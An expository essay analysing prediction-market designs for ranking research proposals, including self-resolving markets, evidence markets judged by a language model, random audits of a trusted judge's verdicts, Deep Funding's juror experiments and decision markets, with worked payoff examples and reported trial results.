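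Traders must also share the same starting beliefs and know how reliable one another's impressions are, so that they can infer from a forecast what the person behind it saw. Research fields often divide into schools that disagree from the start about which approaches can work. Suppose the forecast is 50% and a trader believes 60%, but she knows that most later traders distrust the approach and will lower the forecast to 30%. She expects to lose $10.15 by reporting 60% and to earn $8.23 by reporting 30%. The market then measures the larger school's opinion, and members of the smaller school do best by reporting that opinion instead of their own.

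Impressions also have to be independent given the truth. Reviewers of research proposals have usually read the same papers, heard the same talks and learned from the same few people. If three reviewers like a proposal because of the same published result, and each treats the others' forecasts as new evidence, the forecast rises from 50% to 70%, then 84%, then 93%, although the evidence supports only 70%. Shared sources also weaken the protection against lying. Six later traders who all rely on one blog post add only one trader's worth of information, so they reduce an earlier trader's influence less than the formula assumes.

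Hossain and colleagues describe a newer mechanism, by Srinivasan and others, that addresses this problem by paying people for explanations instead of probabilities. Unlike a bare forecast, a trader's reasons show which part of her information other people already have.

The proof assumes that traders already have impressions of a proposal, which may be the hardest assumption to satisfy because reading takes effort. If a reviewer is right 70% of the time, reading earns her $8.23 on average when the forecast is at 50% and b is $100. When the forecast has reached 95%, reading earns her only $1.60, because there is little left to correct. Allowing for the 21% chance of a flat fee, the sponsor would need to raise b to about $7,900 to cover $100 worth of reading at that stage, and could then lose almost $5,500 on one proposal. If the sponsor doesn't raise b that far, later traders will repeat the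 current forecast without reading the proposal. The last report then contains no new information, and early traders have no reason to expect their lies to be corrected. Srinivasan and colleagues name the cost of effort as an open problem.

The last assumption is that each trader reports once. Under the other assumptions, she would have nothing to add later because her forecast contained everything she knew. But researchers change their minds when they hear an argument, and some would want a second turn. Allowing second turns brings back the problem of bluffing, and a person with several accounts can take extra turns even if the rules forbid them.

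### Honesty is only one equilibrium

Even when all the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that honesty is an equilibrium. As in peer prediction, uninformative equilibria are possible too.

This design makes agreeing on a forecast in advance less tempting than it was under payments for matching a peer. Traders are paid for improving on the previous forecast, so one who repeats it earns zero if the organiser scores her. If everyone has agreed on 90%, the first trader earns $36.81 for moving the forecast there from 50%, and the rest get nothing. Honest traders expect a profit, but once they count the hours they spend reading, they may prefer to skip the work and earn zero.

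Traders can also still coordinate on the applicant's institution, and those who try to correct the forecast then lose money.

Nobody knows yet how people would behave in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step, and Hossain and colleagues, who compare their own 2026 design with this one, cite no such tests. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran experiments on a different rule, in which the market pays traders according to its closing price. They mention one other study of that kind, by Espinoza and colleagues, whose results are confidential for national security reasons.

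### What manipulators can do

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who had criticised *Predictocracy* in 2008 for settling markets without facts, reviewed the new design in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) and considers it an important improvement. If M of a market's N traders are pushing the forecast in one direction, one of them makes the final report with probability M/N, so manipulators become less dangerous as more honest traders join. Manipulators also lose money when other traders correct the forecast. With b = $100, a trader who raises it from 30% to 95% loses $150 if the market closes at 30%, and whoever brings it back down collects the same amount. But an applicant hoping for a $50,000 grant could afford many such losses.

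The fraction M/N also understates the danger, because the other traders respond to the manipulators. Suppose honest reading supports a forecast of 30% and one trader in five always reports 95%. A trader who sees an 80% chance that the final report will be honest earns most by reporting 43%, the weighted average of the two forecasts. None of the other honest traders knows who will be last either, so they all report 43%. The expected final report then rises to 53%, which gives them a reason to go higher again. If everyone outside the manipulating group keeps revising their report to earn the most, the whole market ends up reporting 95%.

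Traders who report honestly regardless of pay can stop this slide. If one trader in five always reports her honest view of 30%, one in five always reports 95%, and the other three care only about pay, those three settle at 62.5%, halfway between the two. Where they settle therefore depends on the ratio of these honest traders to manipulators, and the payments do nothing to produce them. McCluskey notes that Srinivasan and colleagues assume truthful traders will be available. He finds this reasonable if there is even a tiny chance that facts will eventually settle the market, but less reasonable if the final report is certain to settle it.

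The organiser can partly address this by checking identities, so that one person cannot hold ten accounts. Averaging several late reports, as Srinivasan and colleagues recommend, makes pay depend less on a single person. Having trusted people report last solves the problem more completely, because traders are then predicting honest reports.

McCluskey also objects that the design will probably help only where later traders know more than earlier ones. He thinks it would be pointless for a question like how many angels fit on the head of a pin, and unnecessary for an election, which will have a result anyway. His example of a good use is a market opened in spring 2020 on whether social media sites should suppress claims that COVID came from a laboratory. Nobody has settled that question, but people now have better evidence than in 2020, so a trader then would have had a reason to predict today's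 opinion.

A two-week market on a research proposal doesn't obviously pass this test. In the mathematical model, each additional reader adds knowledge by bringing an independent impression. Additional readers do help if they notice different flaws, but they all read the same document, and no new experiment arrives before the market closes. Keeping the market open for years would help with directions that somebody works on in the meantime, but not with those that nobody funds.

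McCluskey also concluded that a market on whether AI will destroy humanity would be biased against scenarios in which the disaster comes before traders learn anything new. A market on safety research would be similarly biased against projects whose value lies in preventing failures that give no early warning, because the final trader would know little more about that value than the first.

### Letting evidence settle the market

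Hossain and colleagues settle the market using evidence instead of the last trader's opinion. In their evidence market, a trader can submit a forecast, a piece of evidence or both. Each piece of evidence either supports or counts against each option. The market closes after K accepted pieces, a number the organiser chooses in advance. Each option's score is the share of those pieces that support it.

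In the main example, traders bet on which language model is best at some task. The evidence is test questions with answers, and each question counts in favor of every model that gets it right. Traders trying to win therefore also build a new test, which is useful to others whatever happens to the price.

The market pays for evidence by lowering b, the sum that scales all payments, as good evidence accumulates. Suppose the forecast is 50%, b is $100, and a trader submits evidence that lowers b to $90 without changing the forecast. She receives 10 × ln 2, or $6.93, whatever the result. If the forecast had been 90%, she would have received $3.25 on average, so the payment for evidence is largest when the forecast is closest to 50%. For a question with two options, the sponsor's total loss on forecasts and evidence is still at most $69.

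A trader who has bet on one option might submit only the evidence that supports it. To limit this, Hossain and colleagues settle the market by a lottery in which better-supported options are more likely to win. A setting called the temperature determines how close the options' chances are to equal. The table shows a market between two research directions, A and B, in which 70 of 100 pieces of evidence support A and 30 support B.

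| Temperature | Chance that A wins | Most that a trader with 10 pieces can change that chance by withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 98% | 50 percentage points |
| 1 | 60% | 5 points |
| 10 | 51% | 0.5 points |

One trader's selective reporting can swing the result at a low temperature. Raising the temperature enough prevents this but makes the result close to a coin toss, which leaves little to forecast. The guarantee about money is even weaker. At a temperature of 1 with b = $100, the proof caps the gain from withholding at $71 for the trader with ten pieces. Getting that cap below $1 takes a temperature of about 42, at which A wins 50.2% of the time. These are worst cases, and the real gain would usually be much smaller. Hossain and colleagues also point out that the funder can rank the options by their scores and use the lottery only to decide what traders earn. This works if traders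 submit everything they have.

The market needs a way to keep out evidence that is wrong, irrelevant or duplicated. Hossain and colleagues use a language model instead of peer prediction, because people checking the evidence may hold bets that depend on it. The model accepts or rejects each piece and explains why. Traders then have a limited time to object. They bid a stake for the right to do so, and the winner writes a counter-argument. The model reads the whole exchange and decides again. If it changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

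The same model also decides appeals, so an error it can't recognise will survive however much money a challenger puts up. Hossain and colleagues admit that the model is a central point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer mistakes. A trader could also learn what kind of writing sways the model's decisions and tailor evidence to it. Hossain and colleagues base their case for the design on mathematics and have not tried it with real traders.

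### What would count as evidence for a research direction?

A test question is a natural unit of evidence about a language model. It takes seconds to run, and each model either answers it correctly or doesn't. Research has no such unit, but some findings come close:

- a replication of the pilot result on which a proposal depends;
- a counterexample on which the proposed method fails, or an error in a proof;
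- a small experiment comparing the method with a named alternative;
- a record of what earlier projects of the same kind promised and what they delivered.

Other people can inspect and dispute all of these today. They are evidence about whether a direction is likely to work, but not about how much its success would matter, so a market that counts only checkable findings will leave importance out of its scores.

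The scoring rule causes problems even for findings that qualify. Every piece of evidence counts equally, so ten minor results outweigh one decisive experiment, and a trader may be able to split one experiment into five pieces that the judge doesn't recognise as duplicates. Each piece also has to count for or against every direction, including unrelated ones. Suppose 60 of 100 pieces concern direction A and 40 of those are favourable, while ten concern direction B and all ten are favourable. If unrelated pieces count against a direction, A scores 40% and B scores 10%. New directions would then lose because few people have studied them, so the rule would be poor at finding neglected work.

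Hossain and colleagues' suggested measure of quality would also discourage some useful results. It divides the number of options a result counts against by the number it supports, and gives zero if it supports none. With ten research directions as the options, a result that supports one and counts against the other nine scores 9. A result that counts against all ten earns its author nothing, although a funder would badly want to see it.

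An organiser could avoid several of these problems by opening a separate market for each narrow claim, such as whether a pilot result holds up, and counting only findings about that claim. Hossain and colleagues list the replicability of scientific findings among their intended uses.

Someone would still have to pay to produce the evidence. Designs for self-settling markets assume that traders already have theirs, but a project in the execution study by Si and colleagues cost nearly $2,700 in researchers' pay alone. If one such experiment lowered b by a tenth when the forecast was 50%, it would earn that much only if b started at about $39,000, and the sponsor could then lose $27,000 on the question. The researcher could earn more by betting before she publishes, like the laboratory in Hanson's neutrino story. With smaller sums, the market would mostly collect evidence that people had already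 produced for other reasons. That evidence could still be worth buying, since negative results and failed replications often go unpublished, and $7 might be enough to get a researcher to share one.

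## Can traders be paid for predicting a judge's later verdict?

A judge whom the funder trusts can weigh how important a research direction is, which a count of findings leaves out. But if one careful evaluation takes a week, a single judge would need almost four years to evaluate 200 proposals. The funder can instead let people bet on what the judge would conclude about each proposal, then audit a random few by having the judge evaluate them in full. Nobody knows during trading which proposals will be audited, so traders have a reason to forecast all of them.

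### Paying on a few random audits

Suppose the funder audits ten of the 200 proposals, or 5%. When trading ends, she picks the ten at random, and the judge rates each between 0% and 100%. Trades on the other 190 pay nothing. The funder scores trades on the ten with the rule from self-resolving markets, using the judge's rating in place of the last trader's report, and multiplies every gain and loss by 20.

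The 20 comes from dividing by the audit probability. Suppose a trade would earn S dollars if the judge evaluated everything. If the chance of an audit is a, the trader instead gets S/a when there is an audit and nothing otherwise. Her average payment is a × S/a, which is still S, so her best forecast doesn't change.

The earlier trade from 50% to 70%, with b at $100, gains $16.70 if the final rating is 80% and loses $17.19 if it is 40%. If the chance of an audit is 5% and payments are multiplied by 20, the trader has a 95% chance of no payment and a 5% chance of gaining $334 or losing $344. If she thinks a rating of 80% is three times as likely as one of 40%, the trade is worth $8.23 on average, the same as if an audit were certain. Without the multiplier, she would still do best by reporting 70%, but the trade would be worth only 41 cents, too little to pay for any reading.

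The drawback is that her pay depends much more on luck. The table assumes that she makes this trade on all 200 proposals and that the judge's ratings are independent of one another.

| Proposals audited | Multiplier | Average total profit | Standard deviation | Chance that she loses money overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | $1,646 | $208 | Almost none |
| 20 | 10 | $1,646 | $656 | 1% |
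| 10 | 20 | $1,646 | $928 | 8% |
| 2 | 100 | $1,646 | $2,076 | 44% |

With ten audits, a skilled trader who covers the whole list is fairly safe. A specialist who understands only one proposal gains $8.23 on average, but she will probably get nothing and could lose $1,022 if the judge rates the proposal at zero. The funder may therefore lose the people who know most about a particular proposal, unless they can sell their information to someone who trades widely.

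The funder's maximum total loss is still about $13,900. She can lose up to $1,386 on each of ten proposals instead of up to $69 on each of 200.

Traders also need enough money to cover the larger losses. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a way for the same money to back more bets in a scheme for funding software. With the 200 proposals, a trader would exchange $1 for 200 tokens, one for each proposal. A token pays ten cents if the judge audits its proposal and nothing otherwise, so it is worth half a cent on average. Betting with these tokens instead of dollars applies the multiplication by 20 automatically and lets one dollar back bets on every proposal at once.

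This payment scheme depends on choosing proposals for audit at random. A judge who picked those with the most doubtful forecasts would catch more errors per audit, but traders would then study only the proposals they expected her to pick. Yeung and colleagues assume random selection when they argue that prices will be accurate, yet they also plan to evaluate projects whose prices swing widely, or that someone pays to have checked. A funder can combine the two approaches by giving proposals with doubtful forecasts a higher chance of an audit and dividing each payment by that proposal's chance. Traders' average payments are then the same as if the judge audited every proposal, as long as every proposal has some chance of selection.

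### Where the idea came from

Hanson's audit lottery of 1990 used a gamble to reduce the amount of judging. Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, applied the same logic to a trusted evaluator with too much to read. In his example, other people spend a month predicting the scores a reviewer would give to 100 research papers. She then reads ten chosen at random, so she can spend 40 hours on each instead of the four she would have if she read all 100.

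Repeating this every month would also show which forecasters are good at predicting the judge's verdicts. Markets that settle on their own prices or reports can't provide such a track record, because there is no outside result to compare forecasts with.

Hanson proposed a much slower version in the same year. Each scientific paper would have a small chance of being studied about 30 years later, when historians of science would rank it against other papers of its time. They would consider how important and original it was, and how influential it would have been if more people had noticed it. Meanwhile, traders could bet on the rank each paper would get.

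Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, called the general idea "distilled human judgement" in a 2024 essay reprinted in Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance*. He was interested in very large numbers of small markets. Skilled people won't spend hours on research to earn a few hundred dollars, but he expected AI traders to give fairly good forecasts even in a market with $10 of trading.

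He then sponsored a test. Ethereum relies on thousands of free software projects, and Deep Funding tries to divide money among them based on how much each contributes. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*, he put up $250,000 for a first round covering more than 40,000 links between projects. AI models proposed a weight for every link, jurors checked a sample, and the models that best matched the jurors won.

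Yeung and colleagues describe the later change from a contest to a market. In the contest, each model had to cover every project, and people could submit several models in the hope that one would win. In the market, people bet only on projects they think they know something about, and they lose money when they are wrong. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that a round with $350,000 to distribute used the market version.

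### How well do people forecast a verdict?

The best evidence about research comes from the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, in which panels of experts graded university departments. Shortly before the results came out, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues opened a market on the average grades of 33 chemistry departments (*Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, 2015). Sixteen researchers and PhD students first gave their own forecasts in a survey, then each had £30 to bet in the market.

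| Forecast | Correlation with the scores | Correlation with the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market prices | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Average survey answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scores from the previous assessment, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

These correlations are much higher than the 0.10 to 0.47 from the technology company's idea market, where a committee of four decided the payouts. But the chemists were judging departments with long records, and anyone could have done about as well by looking up the 2008 scores. The market's numerical errors were smaller than the survey's, partly because its opening prices happened to suit the weaker departments. Half the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had no trades. The organisers also tried to open a market on philosophy departments but could not find enough traders.

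Departments could choose which staff to submit, so forecasting this verdict was not quite the same as judging their chemistry. Those that submitted a smaller share of their staff tended to score higher than the survey had predicted, with a correlation of −0.68 between the share submitted and the unexpected part of the score. A trader interested only in profit would have studied those choices as well as the research.

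Forecasts of grants and prizes have had weaker tests. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* (Mehta, 2026) describes a contest to predict how a grant programme would divide $1.5 million. The best of the eleven models submitted had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random predictions. Random predictions are easy to beat, and the chemistry results suggest that the previous year's grants would be a harder comparison. In 2022, users of the play-money site Manifold bet on which essays would win a contest for new charitable causes, and an enthusiast published the ranking about a month before the prizes. A reader pointed out that the three entries with the highest prices also had the most votes on the forum where they were posted.

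Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) is the company's own account of the closest trial of the full design, a real-money test on Ethereum. For about four weeks, 113 people traded in 16 markets on how the company's chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, would rate particular films if he watched them. If he rated a film 76, meaning that he liked it more than 76% of those he had rated before, a share in that film paid 76 cents.

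Lesaege watched five of the 16 films: the three with the highest prices, one chosen at random, and one he picked himself.

| Film | Why he watched it | Market forecast | His rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *12 Angry Men* | Top three | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | Top three | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Top three | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random choice | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

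The market's average error was 32 points, while a forecast of 50 for every film would have had an error of only 22. Kleros emphasises that a film site's general ratings did worse than the market, with an error of 38. The market's ranking of the films was off by an average of 2.4 places, the largest error possible for five films, while a random order would average 1.6. ChatGPT did much better when it had access to Lesaege's past preferences, with average errors of 19 points and 0.6 places.

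The choice of films explains part of this. The highest of 16 imperfect forecasts are likely to be too high, so checking the top three makes a market look less accurate than checking three at random would. Lesaege added that he mostly rates films he remembers liking, which makes a high percentile harder to reach than traders may have assumed. The test showed that the software could run the markets and pay people correctly. But only one film was chosen at random, so the test provides almost no evidence of how accurate such a market is.

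### The judge's errors become part of the price

A trader who predicts a rating has to predict the judge's biases too. Suppose the judge overrates work in her own field by 15 percentage points. Traders who know this will add 15 points to their predictions for every proposal in that field, and they will make money at the expense of traders who don't.

Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends. If traders can't tell whether the juror will overrate or underrate a project, their best forecast is the average juror's view, so individual quirks don't affect the price. A bias that most of the possible jurors share, such as a preference for established methods, still affects the price because traders can predict it without knowing who the jurors are.

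Random errors are less harmful, since they don't push the average price in any direction, but they can be large. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons in which 51 jurors judged which of two software projects mattered more to Ethereum. When the projects were a varied mixture, two jurors who saw the same pair agreed 89% of the time. When all the projects were important, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the jurors were making independent errors about one true order, 63% agreement means that each was right about 75% of the time. Even a trader who knew the true order would then mispredict a juror's choice about a quarter of the time.

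A funder's shortlist probably resembles the second group. Panels can help, because if five such jurors vote on each pair, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the 63% figure comes from only 60 pairs, and the true figure could be from about 51% to 74%.

Jurors who thought longer did not clearly make better decisions. But they usually spent only one to three minutes on a pair, so this result doesn't show whether a 40-hour evaluation is better than a four-hour one.

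Finding the judges may be harder than correcting them. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of rebuilding the jurors' website for the $350,000 round, reports that about 50 people logged in over three months and about 20 finished, despite publicity from Buterin. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best came from sitting down with people one at a time. In the earlier trial, one juror rated one project, Solidity, 999 times as valuable as another. Combined with the other answers, that rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money.

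David Gasquez, whose model supplied weights for the jurors' website, raised a more basic problem in his notes, *Deep Funding*. Nobody can test whether the final weights are good. He also asked why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly, based on the jurors' comparisons. The market is easier to justify for 40,000 links than for a funder's 50 proposals, which a few willing judges could read in full.

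### When the judge can see the prices

If the judge looks at the prices before deciding, traders are partly betting on their own influence over her verdict. Suppose she would rate a proposal at 30% on her own, and the current forecast is also 30%. A manipulator raises the forecast to 60%, and it stays there.

| Weight the judge gives to the price | Her rating | Manipulator's profit with b = $100 |
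| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | −$18.38 |
| Half | 45% | +$0.41 |
| All | 60% | +$19.20 |

Manipulating the price is expensive when the judge reaches her verdict independently of it. If she gives the price half the weight in her verdict, the manipulator roughly breaks even. If she copies the price, the market is again paying traders according to its own price.

A smaller influence on the judge also distorts honest trading. Suppose the forecast is 50%, the judge's own view would be 30%, and she gives the forecast a fifth of the weight in her verdict. A trader who knows this earns most by moving the forecast to about 25%, because pushing it below 30% also lowers the verdict slightly, which favors the trader's bet.

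Deep Funding's organisers took a risk of this kind. *Lessons from Building Verdict* explains that an AI system estimated how much each project owed to the software it depends on. These estimates set the markets' opening prices and were also pre-filled on the form where the projects' maintainers gave their own judgements. Many maintainers changed only four to seven entries. They may have left a number alone because it was right or because changing it took effort. One contest entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* lists the pre-filled estimates among the data used to predict the maintainers' answers.

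Lesaege was not swayed in the same way. He published the prices of the top three films before watching them, then rated all three far below the market's predictions. But he knew his own taste, and a judge facing an unfamiliar research proposal has more reason to rely on traders' forecasts. She can protect her independence by writing down a rating before she looks at prices. She could still read traders' arguments with the forecasts removed, which might improve her judgement.

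### When the judges hold bets

In a small research field, the people best able to judge a proposal may also be the ones trading on it. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) works out what it would cost to get such judges to report honestly.

In one design, arbiters vote yes or no after trading ends, and each share pays a dollar times the fraction who voted yes. With ten arbiters and seven yes votes, a share pays 70 cents. One arbiter's vote can therefore change the payout by only ten cents, whereas under majority rule it could sometimes change it by a whole dollar.

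An arbiter with 100 shares still gains $10 by voting yes when she thinks the answer is no. To outweigh this, the organiser uses peer prediction, paying each arbiter when her vote matches a partner's. An arbiter who holds n shares will vote honestly, if the others do, when

k ≥ 2n/(mδ),

where k scales the payments, m is the number of arbiters, and δ measures how clear the question is. More exactly, δ is how much likelier an arbiter thinks a yes from her partner is when her own answer is yes than when it is no.

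For a question like who won a basketball championship, δ is close to 1, and k needs to be $20. For the reviewers who are right 70% of the time in the pool of mostly strong proposals, the two probabilities are 66% and 55%, so δ is only 0.11 and k has to be about $180. Removing a $10 temptation for ten arbiters could then cost up to $1,800.

Freeman and colleagues propose to raise this money from trading fees. They find that a fee of 4% to 5% is enough on a clear question if no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money in the market. A research market is much smaller, and with 50 traders staking equal amounts and a δ of 0.11, the same worst-case formula gives a fee of about 80%, which nobody would pay.

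They also assume that trading is anonymous, so the organiser can't ban arbiters from trading. A funder who knows her traders by name could do so. She could also choose the arbiters after trading ends, as Freeman and colleagues recommend, so that few people buy shares planning to vote on them. Even with both steps, the arbiters could all give the same uninformative answer, as in other forms of peer prediction.

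### Waiting for the verdict

A later verdict can be better informed than an immediate one. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* gives the example of forecasting what a trusted judge will say in ten years about how much a policy added to GDP. By then, the judge will have ten years of economic data.

As in self-settling markets, waiting helps with research proposals only if somebody does the proposed work. After ten years, a judge can look at what a funded project found and whether other people built on it, but for an unfunded project she may have only the progress of related work. An audit reduces the work of evaluation, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

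Waiting also drives traders away, because money tied up in a bet can't earn interest elsewhere. The price of a near-certain event therefore stays too low, as with the twenty-year contract in the opening section. The same problem deters people from betting against a very unlikely event, so its price stays too high. Delay thus pulls prices towards 50%. This hardly matters for a ranking if the judge reports on every proposal at the same time, but if the dates differ, a strong proposal can rank below a weaker one whose verdict comes sooner.

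The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open bets to reduce this problem. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the policy in 400 simulated markets. In each, the language model GPT-5.2 ran ten traders with $10,000 apiece. The event they bet on had a true chance of 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw 200 random draws with that chance. The event was either four days or two years away, and traders could put money they hadn't bet into safe or risky investments.

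| Time until the event | Interest on bets | Average price error (percentage points) | Share of wealth held in bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four days | No | 2.0 | 75% |
| Two years | No | 2.8 | 17% |
| Four days | Yes | 2.0 | 74% |
| Two years | Yes | 2.1 | 62% |

The longer wait added only 0.72 points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. Its effect on participation was much larger. Maresca contrasts this small increase with a study of more than 500,000 trades on the former betting site Intrade, which found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with over 100 days to run. Some of that bias may have come from uncertainty about distant events rather than the cost of tying up money.

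The simulation is a weak guide to human traders, as Maresca partly acknowledges. The language models read that the event was two years away but never had to wait for it. Models told to be cautious mostly placed no bets in early trials, so the main experiment excluded them. Human traders might also doubt that the platform or the judge would still be there in two years.

The most important difference between the simulation and a market in research proposals is that the simulated traders received good information without having to work for it. Two hundred draws are enough to estimate a 5% chance quite closely. A person reading a proposal has to spend hours to learn much less, and interest on her stake doesn't pay for those hours. If the verdict is ten years away and she has a 5% chance of an audit, she will probably never learn whether her reading was any good. A funder could shorten the wait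 by asking for verdicts within months on the questions a judge can already answer.

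## What goes wrong when the ranking decides which projects are funded?

A funder who backs the proposals with the highest prices is running a decision market. Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1999 and soon began calling its use in government "futarchy". Open Philanthropy (2014), a US grant-maker, described how an aid organisation could open a market on how much each project would reduce deaths in a region, then fund the projects with the largest predicted effect.

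The organisation would see results only for the projects it funded. Hanson's rule cancels bets on the others and returns everyone's money, so nobody gains or loses on a question that has no answer. Traders' income then depends on which project the organisation picks, and traders can influence that choice.

### How cancelled bets reward lying

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects and will pick the one with the higher market price. The prices imply a 50% chance of success for project A and a 78% chance for project B, with b = $100 in both markets. The trader about to make the last trade believes the true chances are 70% and 80%.

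| What she does | Project the funder picks | Her expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves A to 70% and B to 80%, as she believes | B | $0.12 |
| Moves A to 79% and leaves B alone | A | $5.99 |
| Moves A to 70% and B to 69% | A | $8.23 |

Most of what she knows is about A. If she trades honestly, the funder picks B, the organiser cancels her trade on A, and she earns 12 cents for a small correction to B. To earn money from her knowledge of A, she has to get A funded, either by exaggerating its chances or by understating B's. Understating B's chances earns her more, and she loses nothing on those bets because the organiser cancels them. Either way, the funder backs a project with a 70% chance of success instead of one with an 80% chance.

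The lie works best just before the market closes. If another trader who shares the liar's beliefs has time to raise B from 69% back to 80%, he expects to earn $3.07 by doing so. The funder then picks B, and the liar loses $2.95 on average.

Cancelled bets also discourage people from revealing bad news about the favourite. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%, but a trader knows that solar's true chance is only 33%. If she reports this, the company picks wind, her bet on solar is cancelled and she earns nothing. With b = $100, she could instead lower solar to 41%, just above wind, and expect to earn about $22. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw in a leading research proposal would be in the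 same position.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if a funder always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the most profitable choice for every trader.

### The repair and what it costs

The known fix is to give every project some chance of funding and divide payments by that chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues published the proof that this works in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* in 2011. As with random audits, dividing this way keeps a trade's average payment the same, however likely the funder is to pick the project.

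Suppose the funder draws lots, giving the leading project a 95% chance of funding and the other a 5% chance. In the example with projects A and B, honest trading now earns $8.35 on average, $8.23 from the trade on A and 12 cents from the trade on B. Exaggerating A's chances earns $5.99. Understating B's chances earns $5.28, because the false trade on B now loses money.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a funder cannot avoid the lottery. If a project has no chance of funding, two traders who disagree only about that project receive the same payment for the same report, so no payment formula can give each of them a strict incentive to report their own view.

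With two projects, the lottery only slightly reduces the funder's chance of backing a success. A 5% chance of picking a project that is ten percentage points less likely to succeed lowers the average chance of success by half a point. The reduction can be much larger with fifty proposals and one grant. If each of the 49 lower-ranked proposals gets a 1% chance of funding, the top-ranked one gets only 51%. Cutting their chances to 0.1% each raises the top-ranked proposal's to 95%, but the organiser then has to multiply payments on the other proposals by 1,000. For a market on one of them that opened at 50% with b = $100, this raises the sponsor's largest possible loss from $69 to about $69,000.

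Chen and colleagues describe how to set the lottery's odds for a fixed budget. Each project's minimum chance is the most the sponsor could owe traders on it (before the multiplication) divided by the budget, and the leader gets the rest. Suppose the market's forecasts for 49 weak proposals have fallen from 50% to 10%. The sponsor could owe up to $59 on each, so with a budget of $10,000 each needs a chance of about 0.6%, and the leader gets 71%. A budget of $100,000 would raise the leader's chance to 97%.

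The funder also has to honour the draw. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would knowingly hire the slower of two developers just to keep traders honest. A funder who draws the worst of fifty proposals will be tempted to draw again, and if traders expect her to do so, they again have an incentive to lie. She could reduce this doubt by publishing the odds and letting someone else run the draw.

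Traders face larger risks too, as they do with random audits. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run the repaired market with contracts that people buy and sell. Average payments are the same as under the scoring rule, though the spread of actual payments may differ. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds an insurance scheme that moves the organiser's risk to a third party.

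A funder who mainly trusts one person's judgement can avoid the lottery by asking for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Suppose the funder promises the trader in the first example $100 if the project she recommends succeeds. She expects $80 from recommending B and $70 from recommending A, so she recommends B. Chen and colleagues prove that payments of this general kind work for a wide range of funders' preferences. But the funder gets no ranking and loses the benefit of everyone else's knowledge.

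All these schemes need an observable outcome for the funded project. Without one, funding a project at random doesn't settle the bets on it. A judge's rating of the written proposal can settle them, whether or not anyone funds the project. If the funder has a judge rate randomly chosen proposals, regardless of which ones she funds, she never has to cancel a bet because of her own decision. Traders then have no reason to steer her choice unless they care about it for reasons other than their bets. But the rating can only cover what a judge can tell from the proposal.

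### Why a price "if funded" can mislead

Even if every trader is honest, the price of a contract that is void unless the project is funded may be a poor guide to what funding would achieve. The price reflects how well traders expect the project to do if the funder picks it, and the funder's reasons for picking it may be related to how well it does. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a government can adopt a health measure only when deaths are already high. A market may then correctly predict more deaths with the measure than without it, even though the measure saves lives.

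A funder might reserve emergency grants for projects in trouble. A market predicting how those projects will do if funded would correctly price them low, even though the grants helped them. A funder who interviews applicants and picks those who impress her biases prices upward. Traders will expect any project she funds to have a good team, even if they know nothing about the team.

The 2015 essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* set out this problem in general terms. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight raised it again in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which compares these prices to observational statistics. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, partly because they are richer and healthier in other ways, so the statistic does not show what taking vitamin D would do.

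Dynomight argues that letting prices alone make the decision does not remove the problem, even though the funder's private reasons no longer matter, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. After a week of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are cancelled.

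A is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn more about B before the market closes should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the traders win. If B always lands tails, its price falls, the organiser doesn't flip it and the traders get their money back. Even with a 5% chance that the organiser flips the wrong coin, a contract on B would be worth about 96 cents before anyone knew whether B lands heads or tails.

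Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and, 24 hours before it closed, revealed the truth about coin B. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes a later post in which Dynomight reports that traders priced B far above A before the announcement, although they knew A had the better chance. By the close, the bias was gone.

A research proposal resembles coin B if its pilot results are due shortly before the funding decision. Its early price may be high only because people will soon find out whether it works. That would be a good reason for the funder to wait for the pilot rather than fund the proposal immediately.

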